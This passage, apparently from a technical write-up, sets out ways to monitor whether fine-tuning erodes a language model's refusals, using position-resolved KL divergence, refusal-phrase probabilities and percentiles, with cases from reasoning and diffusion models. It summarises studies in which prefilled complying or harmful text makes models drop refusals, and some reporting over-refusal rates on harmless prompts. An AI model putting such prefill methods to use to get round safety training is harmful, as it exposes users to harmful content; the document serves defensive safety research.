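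If this explanation is right, KL measured on the new task can miss a large drop in refusals. Suppose that fine-tuning multiplies the odds of complying by 100 on every prompt. On a harmless prompt, the model might already comply 99.9% of the time, so the change adds less than 0.001 nats of KL. Even a much larger shift toward compliance would add only about 0.001 nats, because compliance can't exceed 100%. On a harmful request that the model used to refuse 99% of the time, the same 100-fold increase in the odds raises compliance to about 50% and adds 1.6 nats.

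Real fine-tuning won't shift every prompt equally, but the asymmetry doesn't depend on the exact numbers. A general increase in compliance barely shows up on harmless prompts because the model already complies with nearly all of them. Harmless prompts may therefore be a poor choice for measuring the loss of refusals, even if they work well for measuring the loss of mathematical or factual skills, which is what *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing* mostly tested.

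The training data matter as well as the method. *DataShield* scores each training example by how far it moves along the compliance direction and uses the score to divide harmless datasets into high-risk and low-risk parts. Open-ended questions were more likely to weaken safety, and their answers tended to be longer. In a longer answer, the KL from a lost refusal is averaged over more tokens, so the average may understate the change most on the riskiest data.

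### Unsafe rates across the stages of OLMo 3

Most fine-tuning experiments start from a finished model, but the Allen Institute for AI released a checkpoint of its open OLMo 3 models after each training stage, so the intermediate stages can be studied too. The Instruct branch answers directly, and the Think branch reasons first. Both go through supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and then reinforcement learning. Latif and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter versions on SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, two benchmarks of harmful requests.

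| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% |
| Instruct, reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% |
| Think, reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Most of the safety gain came from the first stage of training. DPO then raised the unsafe rate by 2 to 4 points on both benchmarks in both branches. Reinforcement learning lowered it again in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, Instruct on AILuminate, the rate rose by 0.9 points, which may be noise. When Latif and colleagues ran the Instruct fine-tuning checkpoint a second time with the same settings, its rates differed by 0.9 points on one benchmark and 0.6 on the other.

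These figures fit the finding that reinforcement learning tends to preserve earlier behaviour, but they can't isolate its effect because each stage changes both the data and the objective. An increase after DPO might come from the method, the mix of examples or fewer refusals among them. The two branches also use different data, so the higher rates in the Think branch are not necessarily due to reasoning.

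Whether training appears to make a model safer also depends on the judge. OLMo 3 includes models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge, the one trained on general tasks had an unsafe rate of 55.7% on SORRY-Bench, compared with 39.0% for the base model. In a separate comparison of judges, Haiku again rated the trained model less safe, at 67% compared with 50% for the base model. A GPT judge rated the two almost the same, at 31% and 33%, and Claude Opus rated the trained model safer, at 21% compared with 28%.

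Latif and colleagues don't report KL between the stages, but the checkpoints are public, so others could compute it. The step from supervised fine-tuning to DPO is a good place to start, because the unsafe rate rose in all four comparisons. A team could have both checkpoints answer the same harmful requests, record the KL at each position, and check whether the lost refusals are detectable in the average.

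## Measuring divergence position by position

Comparing two OLMo 3 checkpoints, or checking a training run in progress, calls for a separate KL figure at each response position. For a set of *N* prompts, the position-resolved KL at position *t* is

$$\bar D_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x_i, y_{i,<t}) \parallel \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x_i, y_{i,<t})\big)$$

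Here $\pi$ is the current model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $y_i$ is the response text given to both models after prompt $x_i$. The formula averages over prompts but not positions, so 299 unchanged tokens can't dilute a change at the first one.

A response that ends before position *t* counts as zero in the average at *t*. If the software dropped finished responses instead, the average at position 100 would cover only responses that reach that position. These would mostly be compliances, since refusals are often short. The per-position averages would also no longer add up to a sequence KL.

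The best way to measure position is to count tokens from the start of the response. *Sparse but Critical* plots divergence against the fraction of the response completed, which suits long mathematics solutions. But the first five tokens are 12.5% of a 40-token refusal and 0.5% of a 1,000-token answer, so the openings of responses with different lengths don't line up on that scale.

### Building the probe set

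The probe set needs three groups of prompts, each with its own curve: harmful requests that the reference model almost always refuses, borderline requests that it sometimes refuses, and harmless requests. The harmless group shows how much the model's openings have changed overall. The borderline group contains the near ties, where a very small KL can reverse a greedy response. Pooling the groups would bring back the dilution that the method is meant to remove.

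Every prompt should reach the model as a user's message would, with the same chat template, system prompt and tool descriptions. If some customers use the system prompt and others don't, the team needs a version of each prompt with it and a version without it.

The size of the set determines which failures it can detect. Suppose the model has stopped refusing 1% of the harmful requests users send. A random sample of 100 harmful requests has a 37% chance of including none of the affected ones, and a sample of 300 has a 5% chance. Failures confined to one topic are easier to miss. HEx-PHI has 30 requests in each of its 11 categories. That is enough to detect a loss of refusals affecting 10% of one category about 96% of the time, but it would usually miss a loss affecting 1%.

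### Three texts to condition on

After position one, the KL depends on the response text that the models read. There are three useful choices.

The reference model's own responses to the harmful prompts are nearly all refusals. A team can sample them once and reuse them at every checkpoint, so any change in the curve comes from the model, not new text. Measuring divergence on these responses shows whether the current model would still begin the refusals and whether it would finish one it had begun. If the reference model is the first argument of the KL, the per-position values add up to a sequence KL, provided the team also keeps the few sampled responses that comply. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* uses text of this kind to find the tokens on which a safety-trained model and its base model differ most.

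Fixed harmful answers show how the two models differ after a complying opening, even if neither model would write one. Qi and colleagues used such answers to compare chat models with base models. A team can compute the KL in either direction, but the per-position values don't add up to a sequence KL in either case. A low value is also ambiguous. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* warns that reading a harmful passage may make the reference model itself less likely to refuse, in which case the two models could agree because both would keep complying.

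The current model's own responses are the closest to what users receive, and they give a true sequence KL when the current model is the first argument. Qi and colleagues used them to track the model that lost its refusals in six steps. This method requires sampling new responses at each checkpoint, so part of the change in measured KL after position one comes from the change of text.

In a small example, the first token begins a refusal with probability 0.99 under the reference model and 0.05 under the current model. If the response starts by complying, the reference model switches to refusing at the second token 60% of the time, and the current model does so 5% of the time. If the response starts by refusing, the two models behave identically from then on.

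| Text | Model named first | KL at position 1 | KL at position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model's responses | Reference | 2.91 | 0.01 |
| Fixed harmful answers | Current | 4.18 | 0.70 |
| Current model's responses | Current | 4.18 | 0.66 |

While both models still refuse nearly every time, their own responses almost never start by complying, so only the fixed harmful answers can reveal a loss of the ability to recover from such a start.

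At position one, the models have read only the prompt, so the choice of text doesn't affect the divergence. The top row shows 2.91 instead of 4.18 only because the order of the models is reversed. If the three texts produce different values at position one with the models in the same order, the software has a bug, perhaps a mismatch in the chat template.

### Computing the curve from the first steps

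The team runs each model once over the prompt and response together to get the next-token distribution at every position. At each position, the software then sums $\pi(v)\ln(\pi(v)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v))$ over every token *v* in the vocabulary. Amini and colleagues prove that this exact calculation at each position, on text sampled from $\pi$, gives an unbiased estimate of the sequence KL. Its variance is never higher than that of the simple estimate from the sampled tokens' log probabilities.

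The advantage of the exact calculation is greatest at position one, where no text has been sampled yet, so the result for a given prompt has no sampling noise. Suppose the refusal probability has fallen from 0.99 to 0.95. Ten sampled responses have a 60% chance of all being refusals, in which case the k3 estimate would be 0.0009 nats. The exact calculation gives the true value, 0.041 nats, without generating any responses.

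The calculation should use the full distributions, not the truncated ones that a product may sample from. *Sparse but Critical* mainly compares truncated distributions, and uses Jensen–Shannon divergence partly because KL may be undefined when truncation removes a token from one model's distribution but not the other's. The Qwen team found the same sparse pattern with estimates of the full distributions. For refusals, though, truncation could remove the rare complying opening that the calculation is meant to detect. Jensen–Shannon divergence also lacks KL's chain rule, so its values at successive positions don't add up to a divergence between whole openings.

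The team can save the reference model's distributions for the stored texts instead of running that model again. With 300 prompts, 20 positions and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the distributions take up about 3 gigabytes at four bytes per value.

A team should take the first measurement before training, when the two models are identical and every figure should be zero. Anything above zero is numerical noise, for example from running the two models on different software. Because refusals can disappear within a few updates, the next measurements might follow updates 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, then continue at regular intervals. Measuring position one requires only a pass over the prompts, so a team may be able to do it after every update. Every measurement should use the original reference model, even if the training code resets its own reference during training.

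### Limiting the change in refusal rate

Pinsker's inequality barely limits how much the refusal rate can change when the KL covers a whole response, because ordinary changes in wording add to the KL and loosen the bound. The inequality is more useful if the first few tokens determine whether the model refuses, since the KL can then be measured over those tokens alone.

Suppose that the first *K* tokens settle the matter: under both models, a given *K*-token opening either always leads to a refusal or never does. The refusal rate is then simply the probability that the opening belongs to a particular set. By the chain rule, the KL between the models' distributions over *K*-token openings is the sum of the first *K* position-resolved figures. Applying Pinsker's inequality to the openings gives

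$$|r - r_0| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{K} \bar D_t}$$

where *r* and $r_0$ are the current and reference models' average refusal rates on the prompts. The text must come from the first-named model. That allows the current model's responses with the current model first, or the reference model's responses with the reference model first. Both orders limit the same change, so a team can compute both and use the smaller result. Fixed harmful answers support the inequality only when *K* is 1.

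A style drift of 0.02 nats per token, for example, adds up to 0.1 nats over five tokens, so the refusal rate can change by at most 22 percentage points. If the reference model refuses 99% of the time, the two-outcome formula gives a much tighter bound, and a drift of 0.1 nats can't lower the refusal rate below about 92%.

Real openings rarely settle everything. Let $g(o)$ be the current model's probability of ending up with a refusal after opening *o*, and $g_0(o)$ the reference model's. The change in the refusal rate for one request splits exactly into two parts:

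$$r - r_0 = \Big(\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi}[g_0(o)] - \mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g_0(o)]\Big) + \mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi}\big[g(o) - g_0(o)\big]$$

The bracketed part comes from a change in which openings the models write. Since $g_0$ lies between 0 and 1, the square root above still limits this part. The remaining part comes from a change in what follows the same opening, which the KL over the first *K* tokens does not measure. A team has to estimate it by having both models continue from the current model's openings. If the two models' chances of refusing never differ by more than 2 percentage points after the same opening, the limit rises by at most 2 points.

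This matters most when *K* is very small. Both "I cannot help with that" and "I can help with that" begin with the token "I". If training changed only the second token's probabilities, the KL at position one would be zero even though the model had switched from refusing to complying.

### Two checkpoints with the same average

Two checkpoints can have the same averaged KL of 0.014 nats per token over 300-token responses to harmful requests, a total of 4.2 nats per response. One could have the same KL at every position, while the other has 4.1 nats at the first token and the remaining 0.1 spread evenly over the other 299.

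| | Even checkpoint | Spiked checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged KL (nats per token) | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| KL at position 1 | 0.014 | 4.1 |
| KL at each later position | 0.014 | 0.0003 |
| Largest possible change in the probability of any set of first tokens | 8 points | No useful limit |
| Largest possible change for any set of five-token openings | 19 points | No useful limit |

The 8 points come from $\sqrt{0.014/2} \approx 0.084$. For the spiked checkpoint, the same calculation gives $\sqrt{4.1/2} \approx 1.43$. No probability can change by more than 1, so the inequality adds no constraint there.

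If the first token determines whether these models refuse, and the reference model refuses 99% of the time, the two-outcome formula implies that the even checkpoint must still refuse about 97% of the time, while the spiked one could refuse as little as 6% of the time. A dashboard that averages KL over tokens would show the same value for both.

The spike of 4.1 nats at the first token could come entirely from a new way of phrasing refusals, so it doesn't prove that refusals have gone. The other checkpoint's refusal rate could have changed despite its even curve if its refusals depend on later tokens. Its KL over the first 30 tokens adds up to 0.42 nats, which allows a change of up to 46 percentage points.

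### Failures hidden by the mean over prompts

Averaging over prompts can also conceal a failure. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove this in *Beyond Average Safety* for any measure of degradation that can't be negative. The mean can stay at or below $\mu$ while a share $\alpha$ of prompts exceed a higher, unacceptable level $\tau$, as long as $\alpha\tau < \mu$. They prove it by constructing a case where that share scores slightly above $\tau$ and all other prompts score zero.

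KL can't be negative, so the result applies directly. Suppose that in a set of 300 harmful prompts, 15 have a KL of 4.1 nats at position one and the other 285 have a KL of zero. The mean is 0.205 nats. A second run, in which every prompt has a KL of exactly 0.205 nats, has the same mean. If the first token decides whether the model refuses, the model in the second run still refuses at least 87% of the time on any request that the reference model refused 99% of the time. In the first run, the model may have almost stopped refusing 15 requests.

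The 99th percentile distinguishes the two runs, at 4.1 nats in one and 0.205 in the other. The 90th percentile would be misleading because it is zero in the run with the failures. A team should therefore report several upper percentiles and look at the prompts behind the highest values. With 300 prompts, only three lie above the 99th percentile, so the 99th percentile can vary a lot by chance.

Entesari and Fazlyab train models under a limit on the share of safety examples that degrade too far. They measure degradation as the fall in the log probability of a stored safe response, and in their main experiments they aim to let no more than 5% of examples fall by more than 0.1. A monitor can apply the same idea to position-resolved KL by tracking the share of harmful prompts whose KL over the opening tokens exceeds a chosen level.

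If the opening tokens decide whether the model refuses, and their total divergence is below 0.144 nats, the model must still refuse at least 90% of the time on a request that the reference model refused 99% of the time. Ordinary style drift of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 0.1 nats over five tokens, so it would stay below the 0.144 level.

*Beyond Average Safety* illustrates the value of reporting percentiles. Its experiments used a classifier to estimate how likely each response was to be harmful. After Qwen-3.5-9B was trained on news classification data mixed with harmful examples, the defences Vaccine and Booster each left 62.2% of responses above the classifier's threshold, but the 90th percentile of the harm estimate was 0.938 with Vaccine and 0.845 with Booster. For Llama-3.1-8B, the upper percentiles were too close to 1 under every defence to distinguish them well, so Entesari and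 Fazlyab reported the median.

At positions after the first, a prompt's KL also depends on the sampled response. With one response per prompt, a few unusual samples can raise the highest percentiles. Averaging each prompt's KL at each position over several responses before taking percentiles reduces this effect.

### Refusal probability alongside KL

KL rises both when a model starts to comply with harmful requests and when it becomes safer, so a rise alone doesn't show which has happened. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) provides an example of a change that makes a model safer. Its method uses a reward model to adjust a response while the model is producing it, without changing the model's weights. On AdvBench, this cut the harmful rate of a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B base model from 66% to under 6%.

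For one harmful request, Yuan and colleagues plotted the KL between the adjusted and original distributions at each position. It grew as the adjustment proceeded, reaching about 5 at most positions and nearly 8 at some later ones. They attribute this growth to safe tokens appearing and harmful ones disappearing. At the first position, the token whose probability rose most was "However", which in that context signalled a turn towards refusing. But its probability rose only from 0.0002 to 0.0026, which accounts for less than 0.01 nats, so nearly all of the divergence came from other tokens. Neither the size of the KL nor the token with the largest rise shows how much safer the response became.

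Reporting the probability of a refusing opening next to the KL shows whether the model has moved toward or away from refusal. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a compact version of this measure to find training examples that damage safety, subtracting the logit of "Sure" from the logit of "I" at the first response position. The difference between two logits is the log of the ratio between the tokens' probabilities, so a gap of 4.6 means that "I" is about 99 times as likely as "Sure". To test whether the gap still works when a model learns to comply with a different opening, Hu and colleagues trained on harmful answers that began "I can help". The logit for "Sure" still increased significantly.

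However, a monitor that compares only two tokens can miss a shift to a third. Suppose the reference model gives "I" a probability of 0.99 and "Sure" 0.001, a log-probability gap of 6.9. After further training, "I" has 0.05 and "Sure" still has 0.001. The gap is now 3.9, so "I" is still 50 times as likely as "Sure", but the model opens with "Here" about 95% of the time.

Adding up the probabilities of a list of refusing phrases is safer. A phrase's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it, so the software can compute it without sampling. The list should contain phrases such as "I cannot" rather than just "I", which can also begin a compliant response. No phrase on the list should be the start of another, because some responses would then be counted twice. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, two phrases would cover nearly all responses to harmful requests. The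 calculation needs the model's probabilities for all tokens or for chosen ones. Park and colleagues note that the short lists of most likely tokens that many services return aren't enough to compute their margin, a similar measure.

Some evidence suggests that such probabilities track safety. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* identifies 50 tokens that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct favours more than its base model does when answering harmful prompts. When the instruct model was trained on mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples, both its average probability on these tokens and the share of harmful requests it handled safely fell over successive epochs.

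The same work also tests whether the tokens affect safety, by changing their logits in the base model at every step of generation. Raising the logits of the 50 tokens by 5 cut the unsafe rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same to 50 random tokens gave a rate of 35.0%. Blocking the 50 tokens completely raised the unsafe rate only to 41.5%, so the base model evidently had other ways of giving a safe response. A fall in the probability of familiar refusal phrases is therefore a reason to read the responses, but it doesn't prove that the model has stopped refusing.

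### Setting thresholds from harmless runs

Theory gives a KL level below which refusals must be mostly intact, but the level at which a reviewer should start to worry depends on how much the opening of a response normally changes in the team's kind of training. The team can measure this by repeating that training several times with different random seeds, confirming that refusals have survived, and recording the KL curves.

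Zhang and colleagues' results in *DataShield* support this approach. They fine-tuned a safety-trained model on harmless data that their method had scored as low-risk or high-risk, then measured token-wise KL from the original model on HEx-PHI. The KL was minimal after the low-risk data and large after the high-risk data, especially over the opening tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore doesn't have to cause a large early divergence on harmful prompts. But this kind of comparison doesn't show how much harmless runs differ from one another, and a threshold has to account for that variation.

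The team has to confirm that the runs were harmless, because innocuous training data does not guarantee it. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on Samsum, a dataset of dialogue summaries, the unsafe rate rose from 1.8% to 2.0% for Gemma-1.1-7B-IT and from 1.5% to 23.4% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. A Samsum run could help set a threshold for Gemma, but a threshold based on the Llama-2 run would classify a serious loss of refusals as normal.

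A simple rule is to raise an alarm when a new run's value exceeds the highest from the harmless runs. If the new run is also harmless and comes from the same kind of training, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among them, so with *n* harmless runs, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in *n* + 1, or 20% with four runs and 5% with nineteen. Few teams can afford nineteen full runs, but because the damage can appear within a few updates, short runs would at least provide thresholds for the early part of training.

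This rate holds only if the team compares one number per run. A team that watches five positions, three percentiles and ten checkpoints makes 150 comparisons, so it is much more likely that at least one value will exceed its own past maximum. The team can avoid this by choosing a single summary in advance, such as the highest 95th percentile at position one during a run, and using the other figures to investigate an alarm.

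### Changes of style that raise an alarm

Suppose the reference model begins 90% of its answers to harmless questions with "Sure, I'd be happy to help", and the team trains it to answer directly. If that opening falls to 5%, the KL at position one is at least 2.0 nats, although the refusals may be unchanged. Plotting separate curves for harmless and harmful prompts helps here, because the KL rises on the harmless prompts and stays low on the harmful ones.

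Some early divergence is normal. The Qwen team's mathematics models showed it even though they had no safety training to lose. *Sparse but Critical* links this divergence to decisions about how to approach the problem. An early peak is therefore weak evidence of lost refusals unless it is specific to harmful prompts.

Separate curves don't help when training changes the wording of refusals, perhaps from "I cannot" to "Sorry". The following example sorts the first tokens of responses to a harmful request into three groups.

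| | Old refusal wording | New refusal wording | Compliance | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Reworded refusals | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 4.20 |
| Lost refusals | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 4.20 |

The two trained models have exactly the same KL, so no threshold could separate them. A list of only the old refusing phrases would be no better, because it gives 4% for both. Adding the new wording gives 99% and 5%, but the team would have to know that wording already.

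*Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) uses a measure that can separate such cases: the customised model's KL divergence from a safe model minus its KL divergence from a deliberately degraded one. A positive result means the customised model is closer to the degraded model. If the degraded model in the example has the probabilities in the bottom row, the difference is 4.20 for the model that lost its refusals and −0.08 for the one that reworded them. This works only if the team has a degraded model to compare with, and a model that fails in a different way might not move towards it.

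After every alarm, someone therefore has to generate responses and have a judge assess them. The team should start with the highest-KL prompts and sample many responses to each, using the same sampling settings that users get. If the current model complies 5% of the time, the chance of seeing no compliance is 36% with 20 responses and 5% with 60. The reference model should answer the same prompts, and the same judge should assess both sets, because judges can disagree about which of two models is safer.

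If the judge finds the refusals intact, KL will still be large at the next checkpoint, which could make a later loss of refusals hard to see. The team can save the cleared checkpoint and add a second curve that measures KL from it. The team should also keep measuring KL from the original reference model, so that losses too small to raise an alarm between cleared checkpoints still add up on the first curve.

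## Checking for decisions outside the opening tokens

A monitor that covers only the first five response positions can't detect a change that begins at the sixth. This matters little for Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose first two words nearly always show whether it will refuse. Other models begin with long reasoning, follow a format that puts the decision later, or don't generate text from left to right. In these models, the KL over the opening tokens can stay near zero while refusals disappear.

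### Reasoning that always opens the same way

A reasoning model writes a trace, which is a stretch of working, before its final answer. The chain rule splits the sequence KL at the end of the trace:

$$D_{\mathrm{seq}} = D_{\text{trace}} + \mathbb{E}_{\text{trace}\sim\pi}\big[D_{\text{answer given trace}}\big]$$

The model could decide whether to refuse in the first words of the trace, partway through it, near its end, or in the first words of the answer. A five-position monitor covers only the first words of the trace.

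In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where safety fails in small reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They compared each one with an instruction-tuned model from the same family. They found directions associated with refusing in the instruction-tuned model's activations, then measured how far both models' activations pointed along those directions at each token. The directions affect refusals in the reasoning models too. Pushing the 8B model's activations one way cut its unsafe rate on JailbreakBench from 45% to 21%, and the other way raised it to 75%.

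While processing a harmful prompt, the paired models had fairly similar readings. At the first generated token, the reasoning model's reading dropped sharply and the instruction-tuned model's stayed high. Relative to the average size of the readings around that point, the gap grew by 189% for the Llama 8B pair, 100% for the Qwen 14B pair and only 20% for the Qwen 7B pair.

This drop doesn't show in the text. The reasoning models began the vast majority of responses, including those that ended in a refusal, with words such as "Okay" or "Alright". In the final layer, "Okay" had a probability of 0.55, "Alright" had 0.45, and "I" had almost none. A monitor that sums the probabilities of refusing phrases at the start of the response would therefore read about zero before and after a loss of refusals. KL at position one could also raise a false alarm. If training moved the probabilities of "Okay"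 and "Alright" to 0.95 and 0.05, the KL would be 0.41 nats, although either word can lead to a refusal.

Yang and colleagues then replaced the start of the trace and measured unsafe rates on StrongREJECT.

| Start of the trace | R1-distilled Qwen 7B | R1-distilled Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the model | 49.2% | 37.4% |
| The single token "Safety" | 20.1% | 4.5% |
| Safety phrases of 2 to 8 tokens | 15.7–27.8% | 3.5–10.5% |
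| Refusal directions added to the activations | 15.0% | 7.4% |

One token can clearly change the outcome, and longer phrases are not consistently more effective. But the experiment doesn't show that the first token decides the outcome in ordinary use, where that token is much the same whether the model refuses or complies. All the replacement phrases also mention safety, so some of their effect may come from simply raising the subject, which might work just as well later in the trace.

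On harmless prompts, the 8B model's reading also dropped at the first token, while the 7B model's stayed fairly stable, so a drop alone doesn't identify a harmful response. Intervening at the start also made the models refuse more harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of safe questions that resemble harmful ones, an eight-token safety phrase raised over-refusal from 5.2% to 22.4% in the 8B model and from 13.2% to 38.0% in the 7B model.

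Yang and colleagues also trained a single artificial token, a list of about 4,000 numbers, placed between the prompt and the trace. It cut the unsafe rates on StrongREJECT to 2.2% for the 8B model and 4.8% for the 7B model, with over-refusal at 11.6% and 37.2%. A token trained for the front of the prompt instead gave unsafe rates of 41.9% and 64.9%, about 5 and 16 points higher than with no token. The start of the trace is thus a good place to intervene, even though the words models normally write there are weak predictors of what follows.

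### One set of weights, two response modes

Alibaba's Qwen3 models have a setting that turns the reasoning trace on or off, which let Latif and colleagues compare the two modes without changing the weights. They gave each model the same harmful requests in both modes and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge the final answers.

| Model size | Unsafe answers, thinking off | Unsafe answers, thinking on | Change on requests answered in both modes |
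|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% | +6.2 points |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% | +9.2 points |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% | +3.2 points |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% | +1.7 points |

The increase at 8B is just short of statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.0535). A second judge, supplied with SORRY-Bench, also found more compliance at every size when thinking was on. Latif and colleagues ran the 4B and 8B models in a compressed 4-bit form, so the increases might be larger or smaller at full precision.

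When a response counted as unsafe if either its trace or its answer was unsafe, thinking raised the unsafe rate by 5.2 to 13.4 points, a clearly significant increase at all four sizes. Part of the increase comes from the measure itself, because a response with a trace has two texts that can be unsafe instead of one. The increase still matters to anyone releasing an open-weight model, because its users can read the trace.

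The weights are identical in the two modes, so the KL from the reference model is zero at every position in both, and no measure of drift can detect this difference in safety. A team that trains and monitors a model with thinking off, then releases it with thinking on, has measured responses that users won't get. Teams need to measure refusal rates and the KL curve separately in each mode.

### Safe answers after unsafe reasoning

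The trace and the answer can also change separately. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained R1-distilled models with separate rewards for assessing the request's safety in the trace, avoiding harmful content, keeping the answer consistent with the reasoning, and giving useful advice. They tested the models on a benchmark that scores the reasoning and the final answer separately. For comparison, they trained the same models using GRPO with a single reward for response safety.

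| 7B model | Reasoning passes | Answer passes |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 24.6% | 71.8% |
| GRPO with one safety reward | 27.3% | 98.8% |
| Four separate safety rewards | 77.9% | 98.9% |

Training with the single reward made nearly all of the model's answers safe but hardly changed its reasoning score. At least 71% of its responses must have combined a safe answer with reasoning that failed. Much of the improvement may therefore be in how the model gets from its reasoning to its answer, although the reasoning trace could also have changed in ways the score doesn't measure.

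Suppose further training reversed that improvement, so that the same reasoning led to harmful answers again. The KL over the entire trace could stay near zero, with all the divergence in the final answer. Even a monitor that covered the first thousand positions would miss the change if the trace were longer than that.

For the model with separate rewards, by contrast, Sun and colleagues found high KL from the starting model on safety prompts in both the reasoning and the answer, so later training could undo some of the change without affecting the first few positions. The far end of their curve covers only the longest responses, because the average leaves out those that have already ended.

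Some traces never reach a final answer. In Latif and colleagues' audit, VibeThinker-3B produced a final answer to 63.8% of the AILuminate requests, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would lower the unsafe rate to 11.7%, but a model that runs out of tokens hasn't refused. A monitor that starts at the final answer should report how many responses include a final answer.

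### A decision that the model writes down

In *ShallowDefend*, the model states whether it will comply or refuse on a line between its assessment and its reply. To isolate the effect of training, the paper compares the trained model with the untrained one under the same formatting instructions. The KL between them is spread across the assessment, peaks near the decision and falls once the reply is under way. A monitor limited to the first five positions would miss the peak.

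The peak is only indirect evidence about the decision token, because all the models process the same fixed text, an ordinary reply from the original model that contains no decision line. The marked region shows where the trained model usually places its decision in its own replies. A direct measurement would give both models text in the new format and count token positions from the decision line.

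An intervention on 104 held-out conversations gives stronger evidence. The researchers replaced the assessment and decision with standard text ending in a decision they chose, and the model generated only the reply. When the chosen decision was to refuse, even the untrained models always replied safely. When it was to comply, the untrained models' safety dropped sharply, while the trained models stayed far safer. Training had therefore changed the reply as well as the decision. If later training weakened only the model's resistance while writing the reply, KL at the decision line would not detect the change.

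A change in the decision doesn't always matter either. In one version, the models had a third option, which was to redirect the user to something safe. The Qwen3 models there departed from their usual decision in 20–30% of samples under varied sampling settings, but every change was between refusing and redirecting. Such a shift could produce a large KL at the decision line with no loss of safety.

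The decision may also come in a later turn. *ShallowDefend* deals mainly with harmful requests spread over several messages. Before the extra training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the formatting instructions gave harmful replies in 37% of multi-turn conversations based on AdvBench. When the researchers sent AdvBench requests directly, no model gave a harmful reply to more than 9% of them, even with a dozen samples per request. A probe set of single messages would miss a change confined to later turns, so the probe set needs some complete conversations, with positions counted from the start of the final reply.

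### Refusals that turn into answers

A response can open with a refusal and then provide what it has just declined to provide. The earlier formula for the probability of a harmful response left these cases out. Let *u* be the probability that a response with a refusing opening goes on to comply. With *q* and *s* as before, for the probabilities of a complying opening and of backing out of one,

$$P(\text{harmful}) = q\,(1-s) + (1-q)\,u$$

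Suppose *q* stays at 0.001 while training raises *u* from 0.001 to 0.2. The rate of harmful responses rises from at most 0.2% to about 20%, yet the KL over the opening tokens can be exactly zero, and the probability of a refusing opening stays at 99.9%.

This change requires at least 0.88 nats of KL divergence after the opening, by the two-outcome formula. If the turn towards compliance can come anywhere in the next 40 tokens, the divergence might average only 0.022 nats per position, about the same as the style drift in earlier examples, and a position-resolved curve would have no noticeable peak. If the turn usually comes right after the first sentence, counting positions from the end of that sentence would concentrate most of the divergence in one place.

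Such responses also pass crude safety tests. A keyword search for "I cannot" counts them as refusals, as does a judge that reads only the beginning. Shortening long responses for the judge can also remove harmful content. Latif and colleagues' judging code, for example, keeps only the first 4,000 and last 2,000 characters of a longer text.

Most evidence that a model can start to refuse and then comply comes from experiments that supply part of its response. Qi and colleagues' base models sometimes gave harmful responses after a refusing prefill. *ShallowDefend* added part of a harmful reply after a decision to refuse. The untrained models lost most of their safety within a few supplied tokens. The trained Llama model lost it gradually, but the trained Qwen3 model ended up little better than the untrained one. These experiments don't measure how often models switch from refusing to complying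 in ordinary use. A team can find that out by reading complete responses generated without prefilling.

### Models that don't write from left to right

A diffusion language model starts with a response made entirely of blanks and fills them in over many denoising steps. At each step it predicts a token for every remaining blank and keeps some of the predictions. These may be anywhere in the response, so the first tokens it keeps are not necessarily the first ones a user reads.

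In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied two such models, LLaDA and Dream. The refusal words "sorry" and "can't" most often became the top prediction within the first 8% of steps and the first 2–8% of positions, so ordinary refusals come early both in the generation process and in the text.

To separate the two, Wang and colleagues fixed a short refusing or complying phrase at different places in a 128-token response before denoising began. The table gives the unsafe rates on StrongREJECT.

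| Model and type of phrase | No phrase | At the start | A quarter in | Halfway | Three quarters in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA base, refusing | 86.3% | 7.7% | 35.1% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| Dream base, refusing | 66.5% | 10.9% | 35.8% | 48.6% | 60.4% |
| LLaDA safety-trained, complying | 1.3% | 93.9% | 51.1% | 38.3% | 29.7% |
| Dream safety-trained, complying | 1.9% | 74.1% | 20.5% | 5.1% | 5.1% |

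Both kinds of phrase have the most effect at the start of the response, but in LLaDA they still have a large effect three quarters of the way through. In one example, a safety-trained diffusion model opened with a refusal, then gave harmful content after the fixed phrase later in the response. A monitor that checked only the first positions would have recorded a refusal. Dream is much less sensitive to phrases at late positions, so the effect of early steps depends on the model.

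The fixed phrase stays in place throughout denoising, so the table reflects its presence as well as its timing. Wang and colleagues varied the timing in a second experiment. At a chosen step, they fixed a refusal word in any blank where it was the model's top prediction. This lowered the base models' unsafe rates when done in the first few steps and had little effect after step 8. However, later steps have fewer blanks left, so the intervention may also have applied to fewer responses.

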